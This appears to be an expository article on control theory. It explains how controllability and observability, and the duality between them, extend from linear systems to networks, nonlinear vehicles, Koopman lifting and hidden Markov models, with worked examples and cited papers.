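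Fernando's example is a spacecraft near a halo orbit beyond the Moon, whose six state variables are its deviations along three axes and their rates of change. When the thruster for the third axis fails, a controller designed for all six variables becomes unstable, with a mode that grows as e^(0.742t). Next, every position sensor fails except the one for the first axis. The third axis is now neither controllable nor observable, and it oscillates forever. But it doesn't affect the other two axes, so a four-variable controller and observer can still bring the sum of the first two deviations and their rates of change to zero.

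The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the cart that someone can only slide, F = (1, 1) gives FA = (1, 2). The difference between these rows is (0, 1), which picks out the velocity. No input can change the velocity, so the condition fails. But if the cart has a position sensor, an observer can find both position and velocity, and the input −(position + 2 × velocity) brings their sum to zero in one step and keeps it there.

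### Targets in networks

In a large network, people often know which variables affect one another but not how strongly. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2023) study this case in *Target Controllability and Target Observability of Structured Network Systems*, taking z to be a chosen set of *target* variables. A network is *target observable* if some choice of connection strengths makes it functionally observable, and *target controllable* if some choice makes it output controllable. If one choice works, almost every other choice does too. The exceptions are coincidences, such as two tanks that cool at exactly the same rate.

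*Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (2022) had already given the conditions for observing targets, and Montanari and colleagues added the conditions for controlling them. The first condition is that every target has a path to some sensor, for observation, or from some *driver* (an input), for control.

The second condition is where the two problems differ. Suppose variables 2 and 3 affect nothing except variable 1, which has the only sensor:

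x₁(t+1) = ax₂(t) + bx₃(t), x₂(t+1) = 0, x₃(t+1) = 0

The second reading mixes x₂ and x₃, so it doesn't determine x₂. In the dual, all the arrows point the other way, and a driver on variable 1 can set variable 2 to any value. Variable 3 changes along with it, but only variable 2 is a target. Control therefore requires every group of targets to have at least as many variables and drivers feeding into it as it has members. Observation requires that no target belong to a smallest group that feeds into fewer variables and sensors than it has members, even if the others in the group are not targets.

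This problem does not arise when a target affects its own next value. If x₂(t+1) = cx₂(t) instead, the third reading is acx₂(0), which determines x₂(0). Montanari and colleagues prove that the converse holds when every target affects itself in this way, so the network is target observable whenever its dual is target controllable.

Their main example is the neural network of *C. elegans*, a roundworm with about 300 neurons. They modelled each neuron as one variable in a linear system, with the map of connections as the matrix A, and chose 5% of the neurons as targets. No neuron in the model connects to itself, and for such networks there was an existing algorithm for placing drivers but none for placing sensors. Because the network is sparse and the targets are few, it was practical to check that strong duality held. They then ran the driver algorithm twice, once on the original network to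 choose drivers and once with every connection reversed to choose sensors. The number of drivers was about 1.5% of the number of neurons, and the number of sensors was about 1%. With 300 neurons, that means four or five drivers and three sensors for 15 targets.

These numbers may not be the smallest possible, because the algorithm used for the worm is approximate. *Functional target controllability of networks* (2019) notes that finding the fewest drivers for a set of targets is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. The graph conditions also depend on assumptions about the matrix A. *Generic diagonalizability, structural functional observability and output controllability* (Zhang, Fernando and Darouach, 2025) describes testing for the control property and placing sensors and drivers as open problems for general systems.

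The result for the worm also comes from a yes-or-no test, so three sensors may still give useless estimates of the 15 targets when the readings are noisy.

Engineers can still reuse algorithms by reversing the arrows. They can always use a sensor algorithm to place drivers, although it may place more than necessary. Before using a driver algorithm to place sensors, they must check that strong duality holds, because otherwise they may recover only a mixture of a target and something else from the sensor data.

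## What changes when the system is nonlinear

Subtracting one run of a linear system from another cancels the inputs, so an observer only needs to know which states produce zero output. This doesn't work for nonlinear systems. If a sensor reports y = x², the states 5 and 4 give readings of 25 and 16, which differ by 9, but the state 5 − 4 = 1 gives a reading of 1. Observability for nonlinear systems therefore needs a definition that compares pairs of states.

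Hermann and Krener (1977), in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*, call two states *indistinguishable* if every permitted input produces the same outputs from both. A system is observable if no two states are indistinguishable. For linear systems, this agrees with the earlier definition.

Suppose x never changes and the sensor reports x². The states 3 and −3 both give 9 forever, so the system is not observable. But nearby states such as 2.9 and 3.1 give different readings from 3. Hermann and Krener call a system *weakly observable* if every state has a neighbourhood that contains no other state indistinguishable from it. This system meets that definition, and someone who already knows the sign of x can work out x from the reading.

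With an input added, the system becomes x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). If the input is zero, the states 3 and −3 still both give 9 at every step. If the input is 1, the next reading is 16 from the state 3 and 4 from the state −3. The system is observable because for every pair of different states, some input gives different outputs. But an observer who only watches the system while the input is zero cannot learn the state's sign.

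Telling two states apart may require running the system for a long time or moving it far from where it started. Hermann and Krener therefore also define *local weak observability*, which means that an observer can distinguish each state from its neighbours using only motions that stay in an arbitrarily small region around it. All these versions of observability are equivalent for linear systems with constant matrices, but they differ for nonlinear systems, where local weak observability is the one that has a simple test.

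### Repeated derivatives of the output

A vehicle on a flat surface can illustrate the test. *Nonlinear Unknown Input Observability* (2017) gives its equations, known as the unicycle model. In the notation used here, they are

ṗ₁ = v cos θ

ṗ₂ = v sin θ

θ̇ = ω

A dot over a variable means its rate of change. The state consists of the position (p₁, p₂) and the heading θ, measured anticlockwise from the first axis. The inputs are the forward speed v and the turning rate ω. The vehicle can reverse and turn on the spot, but it can't slide sideways. Its only sensor measures its position.

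An observer who records an output continuously also knows how fast it changes, how fast that rate changes, and so on. For a system ẋ = f(x, u) with output y = h(x), the rate of change of h under a constant input is its *Lie derivative*:

L_f h = (∂h/∂x) f(x, u)

Here ∂h/∂x is the gradient of h, the row of its partial derivatives. The Lie derivative is itself a function of the state, so we can differentiate it again, under the same input or a different one. Hermann and Krener's test has three steps:

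1. List the output functions and all their repeated Lie derivatives under constant inputs.
2. Calculate the gradient of each function at the state x. Each gradient is a covector.
3. Count how many of these covectors are independent. If there are n, the system satisfies the *observability rank condition* at x.

A system that satisfies the condition at x is locally weakly observable there. This is because two indistinguishable states give the same outputs under every sequence of constant inputs, so every function on the list has the same value at both. But n functions with independent gradients serve as coordinates near x, so two different states near x must differ in at least one coordinate.

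For the vehicle, the output functions p₁ and p₂ have gradients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). When the vehicle drives forward at unit speed, their Lie derivatives are cos θ and sin θ, with gradients (0, 0, −sin θ) and (0, 0, cos θ). At least one of these gradients is nonzero at every heading, so the rank is 3 everywhere. If the vehicle only turns on the spot, both Lie derivatives are zero and give no information about the heading.

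For a linear system, the Lie derivative of Cx is CAx + CBu. Its gradient is CA, because CBu doesn't depend on the state. Repeating the calculation gives CA², CA³ and so on, which are the rows of the observability matrix. The inputs drop out at each step for the same reason. For the vehicle, the forward speed multiplies a function of the heading, so the inputs remain in the test.

### Brackets of the input directions

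The test for controllability uses the directions in which the system can move. Each constant input defines a *vector field*, which assigns a velocity to every state. For the vehicle, driving forward at unit speed gives g₁ = (cos θ, sin θ, 0), and turning left at unit rate gives g₂ = (0, 0, 1). These are only two directions in a three-dimensional state space, and neither moves the vehicle sideways.

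Alternating between the two motions produces a third direction. Suppose the vehicle drives forward 10 cm, turns left by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), reverses 10 cm, and turns right by 0.1 radians. It ends with its original heading, but about 1 cm to the right of where it started and half a millimetre further forward. If we halve both the distance and the angle, the sideways movement falls to a quarter. The *Lie bracket* gives the direction of this small displacement:

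[g₁, g₂] = (∂g₂/∂x)g₁ − (∂g₁/∂x)g₂ = (sin θ, −cos θ, 0)

This vector points to the vehicle's right. Drivers use a similar effect to park in a tight space. Lecture slides from 2017 by LTH, Lund University's engineering faculty, include a "Fundamental Parking Theorem".

A system satisfies the *controllability rank condition* at x if the vector fields of its constant inputs and their repeated brackets include n independent directions at x. The vehicle has three independent directions at every state. For a linear system, the condition reduces to the usual rank test, because the bracket of the vector field Ax with a column b of B is −Ab, and further brackets with Ax give A²b, −A³b and so on.

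The rank condition guarantees less than controllability. It guarantees *accessibility*, meaning that the states the system can reach from x fill a region of full dimension. That region need not surround x, or include the state that someone wants to reach. For example, let x₂ be the velocity of a machine and x₁ a meter that accumulates the square of the velocity:

ẋ₁ = x₂²

ẋ₂ = u

Lie brackets give two independent directions at every state, so an operator can reach a two-dimensional region of states but can never return from a higher meter reading to a lower one.

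The vehicle avoids this problem because it can reverse every motion. In a theorem from 1939, Chow had dealt with paths that a system may follow both forwards and backwards. Krener's PhD thesis, according to UC Davis' *Arthur Krener*, proved a version that respects the direction of time. Gauthier (2009), in *Observability (deterministic systems) and realization theory*, explains that the difference disappears if each available motion has an available opposite. The rank condition then implies that every state is reachable. We can also check this directly for the vehicle, which can turn towards its target, drive there and turn to the desired heading. (Gauthier calls any system that satisfies the rank condition "controllable", so readers should check which meaning an author intends.)

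Failing a rank condition at one state does not prove that the system is unobservable or uncontrollable there. If the state x never changes and the sensor reports x², the gradient of the reading is 2x, which is zero at x = 0. The observability test fails there, although 0 is the only state that gives a reading of 0. Hermann and Krener prove that a locally weakly observable system satisfies the observability rank condition on an open, dense set of states, so such failures are exceptional. The corresponding result holds for controllability.

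Their results are stronger for *analytic* systems, whose equations are built from functions with convergent power series, such as polynomials and sines. For these systems, the controllability rank condition is equivalent to local weak controllability. If an analytic system satisfies that condition, the observability rank condition is also equivalent to local weak observability. This dependence on controllability has no counterpart in the linear theory, where inputs don't affect observability. If an input can move x, so that ẋ = u, the list of functions for the sensor x² also includes 2xu. Its gradient is 2u, which is nonzero at x = 0 under any nonzero input, so the exception disappears.

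Martinelli (2020) extended both rank conditions to nonlinear systems whose equations change with time, and applied them to a lunar module, which gets lighter as it burns fuel. The module satisfies the local controllability condition even if its main engine delivers constant power. It is locally observable except for its yaw angle.

### The vehicle linearized at rest

Engineers often start with a linear approximation near an operating point. If the vehicle is parked at the origin with heading zero, both inputs are zero, and a small change in the heading does not make it move. The approximation is therefore

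ṗ₁ = v

ṗ₂ = 0

θ̇ = ω

A is the zero matrix, and the controllability and observability matrices both have rank 2, so the linear model is neither controllable nor observable. The inputs can't change the sideways position p₂, which is observable, and the outputs don't reveal the heading, which is controllable. Neither variable decays on its own, so the linear model isn't stabilizable or detectable either.

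The linear model is correct to first order, but the parking manoeuvre is a second-order effect. A 10 cm drive and a turn of 0.1 radians produce a sideways movement proportional to their product, which linearization discards. The position sensor's information about the heading also comes from a product, the speed multiplied by a function of the heading, so the sensor provides no such information when the speed is zero.

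According to the LTH slides, a nonlinear system is locally controllable if its linearization is controllable, and a similar result holds for observability. A nonlinear system may still be locally controllable or observable if its linearization is not.

### Observability that depends on the input

In a nonlinear system, unlike an LTI system, the input can affect whether part of the state can be determined from the outputs. For example, if a vehicle whose only sensor measures position is parked or turning on the spot, its readings are the same for every heading. Once it drives forward, two position readings are enough to determine the heading.

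If each position coordinate has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the heading estimated from two readings a metre apart has an error of about 8 degrees. If the readings are ten metres apart, the error falls to about 0.8 degrees. If the vehicle stays parked, averaging a million readings gives a very accurate position but no information about its heading.

*Empirical Observability Gramian for Stochastic Observability of Nonlinear Systems* (Powel and Morgansen, 2020) calculates this effect for a similar vehicle, with speed as a fourth state variable and acceleration as an input. It uses an *empirical Gramian*, which requires only a simulator. The user perturbs each initial state variable slightly in both directions, simulates the outputs, and combines the differences as in an ordinary Gramian. With the vehicle at rest and no input, the Gramian's smallest singular value was zero,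 so at least one direction of the state was hidden. With a constant acceleration of 1, it was 2.44, above the approximate threshold of 1.68 needed to conclude that the vehicle is weakly observable.

Powel and Morgansen point out that random jolts also move the vehicle along its heading, so the acceleration doesn't have to be deliberate. But an observer who doesn't know whether a jolt pushed the vehicle forwards or backwards can't distinguish its heading from the opposite one.

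Some nonlinear systems are observable only when they move in particular ways. *Accurate position tracking with a single UWB anchor* (2020) analyses a robot that measures its distance from one radio beacon, as well as its own heading and velocity. The robot satisfies the observability rank condition only while it is moving and not heading straight towards or away from the beacon.

A similar effect occurs in flight. Cellini, Boyacıoğlu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and exploiting active sensing motifs for estimation*, simulated a drone flying in wind and tested which manoeuvres reveal which quantities. They perturbed the initial state, as in an empirical Gramian, and calculated the smallest error variance that each set of sensors allows. If the drone senses only its heading, its direction of travel and the direction of the airflow, the wind direction is observable during turns but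 not in straight flight. These sensors measure only directions, not speeds, so several winds can explain the same readings at any moment.

Better sensors can make the manoeuvre unnecessary. When Cellini and colleagues added measurements of airflow speed and the drone's ground speed, the wind direction became observable in straight flight. With another set of sensors, without an airflow sensor, none of the manoeuvres made it observable. Choosing inputs can compensate for some missing sensors but not all.

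In a nonlinear system, inputs can affect the estimation error, so the separation principle for linear systems does not carry over and controllers are harder to design. Suppose a controller brings a vehicle to its target and holds it still. If small disturbances then turn the vehicle, its position sensor can't detect the change, because the controller has stopped the motion that revealed the heading.

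Gauthier describes Sussmann's theorem that every observable analytic system has a *universal input*, a single input that distinguishes every pair of states. For the vehicle, driving forward at constant speed is one. Almost all inputs are universal in a precise mathematical sense, but operators don't choose inputs at random. The exceptions include doing nothing, which many systems do much of the time. Even a very long record of ordinary operation can therefore contain no information about a variable that a short experiment would reveal. This is also a reason to test AI agents actively.

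### Local answers to global questions

A system can pass the observability rank test at every state and still have states far apart that give identical sensor readings under every input. In an example from Hermann and Krener, the state x is a number whose rate of change is the input, ẋ = u, and the sensors report cos x and sin x. We can picture x as the total angle a wheel has turned. The system satisfies both rank conditions at every state. But a full turn of the wheel returns the sensors to their original readings, and no input reveals how many turns the wheel has made.

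Hermann and Krener construct an observable system with the same responses by treating angles that differ by full turns as one state, so the line of possible angles becomes a circle. This discards the number of turns, which may matter if it affects something else. If the wheel winds up a cable, for example, the number of turns determines when the cable will snap.

The robot with the radio beacon has a similar ambiguity. It passes the local test while driving past the beacon in a straight line, but it would measure the same distances if its path ran equally far from the beacon on the other side. Unless the robot already has information about whether the beacon is on its left or right, it has to turn to find its position.

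Local tests of controllability have the same limit. For example, a weak input might push a ball that rolls with friction in a landscape with two valleys. Near the bottom of either valley, the linearized system is controllable, so the input can bring the ball to any nearby position and velocity. But the input may still be too weak to push the ball over the ridge into the other valley.

### Why transposition no longer gives a dual

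The two rank conditions look alike. The controllability condition starts with vector fields and adds their Lie brackets, while the observability condition starts with gradients and adds Lie derivatives. Hermann and Krener describe the relationship as the duality between vector fields, which assign a vector to each state, and differential forms, which assign a covector to each state. This duality explains the similarity but doesn't produce a second, dual system.

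For a linear system, the observability test produces the rows C, CA, CA² and so on, which are the same at every state. Their transposes are fixed directions in which inputs can move the dual system. For the vehicle, the test produces the rows (0, 0, −sin θ) and (0, 0, cos θ), which change with the heading θ. Transposing these rows does not give a state equation whose Lie brackets would reproduce the rest of the test.

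A deeper obstacle is that the observability of a nonlinear system can depend on its inputs. The vehicle's heading is no longer observable if we remove the input for forward speed, whereas removing the position sensor has no effect on controllability. In the linear duality, the dual's state equation uses only A and C, so the original inputs don't affect whether the dual is controllable. Any nonlinear construction that followed this rule would produce the same dual with or without the forward speed input, so the dual's controllability could not match the vehicle's observability in both cases.

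Analogy can still suggest theorems, but each needs its own proof. If the controllability test gives the same number of independent directions at every state, the state space divides into surfaces, and motions run forwards and backwards can connect any two states on the same surface. The matching result for observability fails, because merging indistinguishable states doesn't always produce a smooth, smaller state space. Hermann and Krener present a counterexample due to Sussmann, in which the states x and −x are indistinguishable only if they lie more than one unit from zero. Merging them turns a line into a loop with a ray attached, which isn't smooth because three branches meet at the junction. A weaker version holds if one merges two states only when a continuous path of indistinguishable states connects them.

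Duality holds again if the dual system's state is allowed to be a function of the original system's state. *Nonlinear Sampled-data Systems* (2025) traces this idea to Kalman.

### Linearizing along a trajectory

Linearization works better if the operating point moves. We choose a planned motion, called the nominal trajectory, and describe the system by its small deviations from it. If δx, δu and δy are the deviations in the state, input and output, then to first order

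δẋ = A(t)δx + B(t)δu

δy = C(t)δx

The matrices contain the partial derivatives of f and h along the nominal trajectory, so they usually vary with time.

Suppose the vehicle's nominal trajectory is a straight drive along the first axis at constant speed v. Deviations along the path are directly visible and steerable. For the sideways position and the heading,

δṗ₂ = vδθ

δθ̇ = δω

The linearized equations have the same form as those of the frictionless cart in continuous time. The sideways deviation corresponds to the cart's position, v times the heading deviation to its velocity, and steering to the force. The linearized vehicle is therefore both controllable and observable for any nonzero v. At v = 0 the two equations decouple and both properties fail, as they did for the parked vehicle.

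The earlier bound of 12/T³ on the variance of the cart's estimated velocity after a time T also carries over. Since the heading deviation is the velocity divided by v, the bound for the heading is 12/(v²T³). Halving the speed quadruples the bound, which grows without limit as the vehicle slows to a stop.

Duality also holds for the deviations, because they follow a linear system. *Detectability via observability in a nonuniform framework* (Huerta and Monzón, 2025) gives two ways to construct the second system when the matrices vary with time. One is the time-reversed dual described earlier. The other, the *adjoint* system, has the matrices −A(t)ᵀ and −C(t)ᵀ and runs forward in time. Over any interval, the observability Gramian of the original system equals the Gramian for driving the adjoint to zero.

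But this duality applies only to one trajectory. A drive along a different path has different matrices and therefore a different dual, and these duals may not all be linearizations of a single nonlinear system.

The approximation is also reliable only near the nominal trajectory. For the vehicle, it replaces the sine of the heading deviation with the deviation itself. If the vehicle faces the opposite way, the deviation is π, and the linear model predicts that the vehicle will move about 3.1 metres sideways for every metre it drives, when it actually doesn't move sideways at all.

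Islam and Bhadani (2026), in *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs*, apply this method to neural networks that represent differential equations. They state that the Gramian tests are exact for the linearized network but only local, first-order indicators for the network itself. A network with several resting states can settle into different ones depending on the region where it starts, and states in different regions can produce the same outputs. Their experiment does not test this difficulty, because they trained a network to reproduce a linear electrical circuit that has a single resting state under the constant voltage they applied. The Gramians had full rank along the trajectories they tested.

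A linearized Gramian can also misjudge which variables are easier to observe. *A Koopman Operator Approach for Computing and Balancing Gramians* (Yeung, Liu and Hodas, 2017) studies a system with two state variables and sensors that measure their squares. The linearized Gramian had diagonal entries of 1.2 for the first variable and 10.0 for the second, which suggests that the second affects the outputs much more. In the paper's simulations, however, the first variable produced the larger outputs because it was unstable and grew over time. The linearization was fairly accurate early in the motion but not later.

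Estimators face a further difficulty because they usually linearize around their own estimate of the state. Suppose x is fixed at 3 and the sensor reports x² without error. An estimator that starts at −1 predicts a reading of 1 but receives 9. Near −1, the reading rises as x falls, so the estimator lowers its estimate. If each correction removes the whole discrepancy in the linearized model, the next estimates are −5, −3.4 and −3.02, and they settle at −3. An estimator that starts at exactly 0 makes no correction, because the slope of x² is zero there.

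Cellini and colleagues make the same criticism of Kalman filters used on nonlinear systems, which incorporate a measurement correctly only if their estimate is already accurate. They trained a neural network to estimate the wind direction from a window of a drone's readings, without a starting guess. Its estimates were accurate only when the drone was turning, as their observability analysis had predicted. They therefore combined the network with a Kalman filter and gave the network's estimate more weight when the drone's recent motion made the wind direction observable.

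## Duality recovered on functions and probability distributions

In his 1968 lectures, Kalman described the duality principle as "not yet known to be valid outside the linear area". He thought the difficulty was finding the right statement rather than proving it, and the last chapter proposes one. In the linear case, the dual system's state is a covector, which is a linear function of the original state. Kalman's proposal allows the dual's state to be any function of the original state, linear or not.

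Suppose a system runs until time 0, and an observer records its outputs from then on, with the later inputs fixed in advance. The past inputs determine the state at time 0, which determines the later outputs. Let f be the map from past inputs to later outputs. The observer uses some rule r to compute a number from the outputs, such as "average the first two readings" or "1 if the third reading exceeds 5, otherwise 0". The *dual* of f turns r into the function r∘f, which applies f and then r. Past inputs that lead to the same state give the same outputs, so r∘f depends on the past inputs only through the state.

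The dual is linear however nonlinear f is. Adding the results of two rules r and s gives another rule, and

(r + s)∘f = r∘f + s∘f

Kalman calls a function of the state *observable* if some rule calculates its value from the outputs, whatever the state is. His theorem is that **the observable functions of the state correspond exactly to the reachable states of the dual**. The dual's inputs are these rules, and two rules take the dual to the same state exactly when they calculate the same function of the original system's state. The theorem requires each rule to use only finitely many output readings, so that one input to the dual can end before the next begins.

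For example, take the sensor that reports x² when x never changes. Rules can turn its readings into x⁴, |x| or any other function that has the same value at x and −x. These functions are the dual's reachable states, and x is not one of them. If an input adds 1 to x at every step, the first two readings are x² and (x + 1)². Subtracting x² and 1 from (x + 1)² gives 2x, and halving that gives x. The dual for this input can therefore reach every function of x. Kalman's construction fixes the inputs first, so different inputs can give different duals.

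If the system is linear and the observer may use only linear rules, the finiteness condition holds automatically, the dual has as many dimensions as the original, and the theorem becomes the ordinary duality theorem. For nonlinear systems, Kalman warns that the answer depends on which rules the observer may use. The theorem doesn't give the size of the dual's state space.

### A state that takes infinitely many readings to determine

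Kalman illustrates these warnings with a system whose state is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. At each step the state doubles and loses its whole-number part, and the sensor reports only which half of the interval the state is in:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) mod 1

y(t) = 0 if x(t) < ½, and 1 otherwise

Starting from 0.625, the state goes to 0.25, then 0.5, then 0, where it stays. The readings are 1, 0, 1, and then 0 at every later step. These are the binary digits of 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary, because doubling moves the digits one place to the left and the sensor reads the first digit after the point.

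Two different states differ in at least one digit, so their readings eventually differ and the system is observable in Hermann and Krener's sense. But n readings only narrow the initial state to an interval of width 1/2ⁿ. After ten readings, the observer knows the initial state to within about a thousandth, and infinitely many candidates remain. Every further reading adds information, whereas in a linear system readings stop adding any after a certain number.

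If each rule uses finitely many readings, the observable functions are those that depend on finitely many digits. Whether x is at least ¼ is observable because it depends on two digits, but x itself is not observable because it depends on infinitely many. If rules may use the whole infinite record, every function of the state is observable, but Kalman's dual is no longer a dynamical system.

Kalman also considers an observer who knows that x is a fraction. The binary digits of a fraction eventually repeat, and he describes an algorithm that guesses the fraction from the digits so far. The guess becomes correct after finitely many readings, but the observer can't tell when this has happened. After the ten readings 0101010101, one third is a sensible guess, although infinitely many other fractions begin with the same digits.

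The present state is harder to determine, because the past readings are the digits that doubling has already removed, while the present state consists of the digits that remain. If the digits of the initial state are independent, like coin tosses, even a million past readings give no information about the present state. The observer then learns the initial state more and more precisely without ever learning the present one. This cannot happen in an observable linear system, which is always constructible.

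### Koopman's operator

In the 1930s, Bernard Koopman proposed studying a dynamical system through functions of its state, as Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman operator theory*, explain. For a system x(t+1) = F(x(t)), the *Koopman operator* K turns a function g into the function

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

(Kg)(x) is the value of g one step after the system is in state x. K is linear for the same reason that Kalman's dual is, and *Nonlinear Sampled-data Systems* equates the two ideas. For a linear system and a covector w, the function Kw is wA, so K moves covectors as the linear dual does.

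Replacing a nonlinear system on states with a linear one on functions of those states, or on probability distributions over them, is called *lifting*. Mezić and colleagues give an example in which three functions are enough:

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + x₂(t)² + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.9x₂(t)

The square of x₂ is multiplied by 0.81 at every step. If q = x₂² becomes a third state variable, the first equation is x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + q(t) + u(t), and the resulting lifted system is linear. If the only sensor reads x₁, the lifted system's observability matrix has rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1.81), so its rank is 2. The readings determine x₁ and x₂² but not x₂, which is correct because the sign of x₂ never affects x₁.

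A lifted system can fail the rank test even if the original system is observable. Suppose x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) and the sensor reports x³. If the lifted variables are x and x³, the sensor reports only the second, which is multiplied by 0.729 at every step regardless of the first. The rank is therefore 1 instead of the required 2, even though the cube root of the reading gives x. The test fails because it covers every pair of numbers, while the real system produces only pairs in which the second number is the cube of the first. Passing the test still proves that the original system is observable, provided that the lifted variables determine its state.

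For most systems, no finite list of functions is sufficient. For x(t+1) = x(t)², lifting x requires x², which requires x⁴, then x⁸, and so on. Engineers therefore usually fit a finite matrix to recorded data and accept an error. Mezić and colleagues describe invariance proximity, which measures the worst relative error from cutting off the list. A rank test on a fitted matrix tests the approximation, so its result may not hold for the system itself.

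### A different dual for each input

Inputs restrict exact lifting further. Mezić and colleagues report that a nonlinear system has an exact, finite LTI lifting only if, in suitable coordinates, the inputs enter linearly and every nonlinear term depends only on variables that the inputs can't affect, such as x₂ in their example.

For other systems, one can use a separate Koopman operator for each constant input. The vehicle from the previous section shows how this works. Let c = cos θ and s = sin θ replace its heading θ. Its equations become

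ṗ₁ = vc, ṗ₂ = vs, ċ = −ωs, ṡ = ωc

For any fixed forward speed v and turning rate ω, these equations are linear in the four variables. With a position sensor, the observability matrix has rank 4 when the vehicle drives straight ahead and rank 2 when it is parked. The dual system is therefore controllable in the first case but not in the second.

For a finite automaton, a function of the state is a list with one number per state, and each input symbol has its own Koopman operator, a matrix of zeros and ones. Kalman cites Moore's 1956 paper for the complication that determining an automaton's initial state may require several experiments.

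Suppose a machine has four states and a lamp that is lit only in state 4. Button P takes state 1 to state 4 and state 2 to state 3. Button Q takes state 2 to state 4 and state 1 to state 3. States 3 and 4 never change. For any two initial states, some button press distinguishes them, so the machine is observable. But if the lamp is off at first and stays off after an experimenter presses P, the machine started in state 2 or 3 and is now in state 3 either way, so no later press can reveal where it started. To find out, the experimenter needs a second copy of the machine in the same initial state, or a way to return the first one to that state.

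### An observer for the lifted system

*A Dual Koopman Approach to Observer Design for Nonlinear Systems* (Mohet, Mauroy and Winkin, 2025) uses lifting to estimate the state of a nonlinear system with no inputs. Koopman's own system is awkward for this purpose because it starts from the sensor function, which is already known, and outputs the value of a function at the unknown initial state. The paper therefore uses the adjoint operator, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of the transpose, which acts on representations of states.

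Each state x corresponds to a function k_x whose inner product with any function g in the function space is g(x). With a single real state variable, k_x amounts to the infinite list 1, x, x², x³ and so on. When the nonlinear system moves from x to x′, the adjoint operator, which is linear, maps k_x to k_x′. Each sensor reading is also a linear function of k_x. An ordinary linear observer can therefore estimate k_x from the readings.

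**The nonlinear system is observable if and only if the lifted system's readings distinguish k_x from k_x′ whenever x and x′ are different.** Mohet and colleagues call this property of the lifted system *pointwise* observability, and they prove a similar equivalence for detectability. The proof is short because the two systems produce the same readings. The equivalence doesn't extend to the stronger property that the readings distinguish all elements of the function space, including those that don't represent any state. With the sensor that reports x³, the lifted system has the pointwise property but not the stronger one.

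This equivalence relates observability to observability, not to controllability. Koopman's operator already describes Kalman's dual, so its adjoint describes the dual of the dual, which is a lifted version of the original system.

The observer requires much stronger assumptions than the equivalence does. All states in the region under study must converge to a single resting state, and the system and sensor functions must have convergent power series. The decay rates near the resting state must all differ, and none may be a sum of whole-number multiples of the others, so rates of 1 and 2 are not allowed. Under these assumptions, the system is observable if each of its n basic modes affects at least one sensor.

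These assumptions exclude systems with two resting states or a lasting oscillation. They also make the task easier, because an observer that always estimates that the system is at rest will eventually be almost right. The lifted observer's advantage is speed, since its error can shrink at any chosen exponential rate if the sensors detect all the modes that decay more slowly than that rate.

### Hidden Markov models

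If a system moves at random and its sensors are noisy, the readings usually can't determine its state exactly. In a *hidden Markov model* of such a system, the probabilities of the next moves depend only on the current state, and an observer sees only readings that depend on the state and on chance. *Duality for Nonlinear Filtering I* (Kim and Mehta, 2022) uses van Handel's definition of observability, under which a model is observable if different probability distributions for the initial state always produce different probability distributions for the readings.

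Whether duality extends to such models had been in doubt. In 2008, Todorov argued that Kalman's duality between estimation and control was "an artifact of the LQG setting", meaning linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. Kim and Mehta answer with a dual whose state Y is a function of the hidden state. Let Z be the readings added up over time and h(x) the average reading in state x. If G is the operator that gives the average rate of change of a function as the hidden state moves, the dual for one sensor is

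−dYₜ(x) = [GYₜ(x) + h(x)(Uₜ + Vₜ(x))]dt − Vₜ(x)dZₜ

The equation runs backward from the final time, when Y is a constant. Its input U is the weight the observer gives to each reading, and this weight may depend on earlier readings. The solution also includes V, which ensures that Y at each time depends only on the readings up to that time. The dual is controllable if, for every function of the hidden state, some choice of weights and final constant brings Y at time 0 to that function, or as close to it as desired. **The hidden Markov model is observable if and only if this dual is controllable.** The model is detectable if and only if the dual is stabilizable.

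A machine that is either working or faulty gives the simplest example. Suppose it breaks down at a rate of 0.1 per day and gets repaired at a rate of 0.9 per day. In this case weights fixed in advance are enough, so V is zero. Let D be the value of Y when the machine is faulty minus its value when the machine is working. The dual equation then gives

−dD/dt = −(0.1 + 0.9)D + (h(faulty) − h(working))U, with D = 0 at the final time

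If a faulty machine has a different average reading from a working one, the weights can drive D to any value. The final constant can shift both values of Y together, so the dual can reach every function of the two states and the model is observable. If the average readings are equal, D stays at zero and the dual can reach only constants. The term −D describes how the influence of the machine's initial state fades over time. A reading taken after one day has 37% as much effect on D at time 0 as one of the same weight taken at the start.

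The machine is detectable even with a useless sensor. The observer's estimated probability of a fault converges to 10%, the long-run share of time that the machine spends broken, whatever the observer first believes. Kim and Mehta show that a system is detectable with any sensor if the probability distribution of its hidden state eventually stops depending on the starting state. Detectability is therefore a weaker property here than in the noiseless linear theory. A wrong initial belief stops mattering, but the observer may never find out whether the machine is currently faulty.

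When there are finitely many states, the functions the dual can reach form the smallest linear space that contains the constants and is closed under applying G and multiplying by h. The model is therefore observable whenever h has a different value in every state, however the hidden state moves.

Multiplication by h has no counterpart in the linear theory. Suppose there are three types of machine, with average readings of 0, 1 and 2, and machines never change type. A population with equal numbers of the first and third types has the same average reading as one made up only of the second type. But if an observer multiplies two separate readings from each machine and averages the products across machines, the observer gets 2 for the first population and 1 for the second. Weights can produce this product because the weight on the second reading can depend on the first.

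For linear models with Gaussian noise, Kim and Mehta recover Kalman's dual exactly. They allow only weights fixed in advance and linear functions of the state, so Y becomes a covector p and V disappears. In the notation used here, the equation becomes −dp/dt = Aᵀp + Cᵀu.

The theorem requires Gaussian noise added to every reading, and Kim and Mehta point out that this excludes noiseless sensors. It therefore doesn't apply to the doubling example or to a vehicle whose sensor measures its position perfectly.

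### A transformer-like filter

A *transformer*, the type of neural network behind most language models, takes a sequence of tokens (pieces of text) and calculates a probability for each possible next token. *Dual Filter* (Chang and Mehta, 2025) studies the same prediction problem for tokens that come from a known hidden Markov model. It extends the duality to discrete time and a finite vocabulary, where the noise is no longer Gaussian.

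Chang and Mehta estimate a function F of the hidden state by adding a weighted sum of the coded tokens to a constant. As in the continuous-time dual, the weights can depend on earlier tokens. They prove that the mean squared error of this estimate equals the control cost when the weights are the inputs to a backward dual system. The weights that minimize the error therefore solve an optimal control problem.

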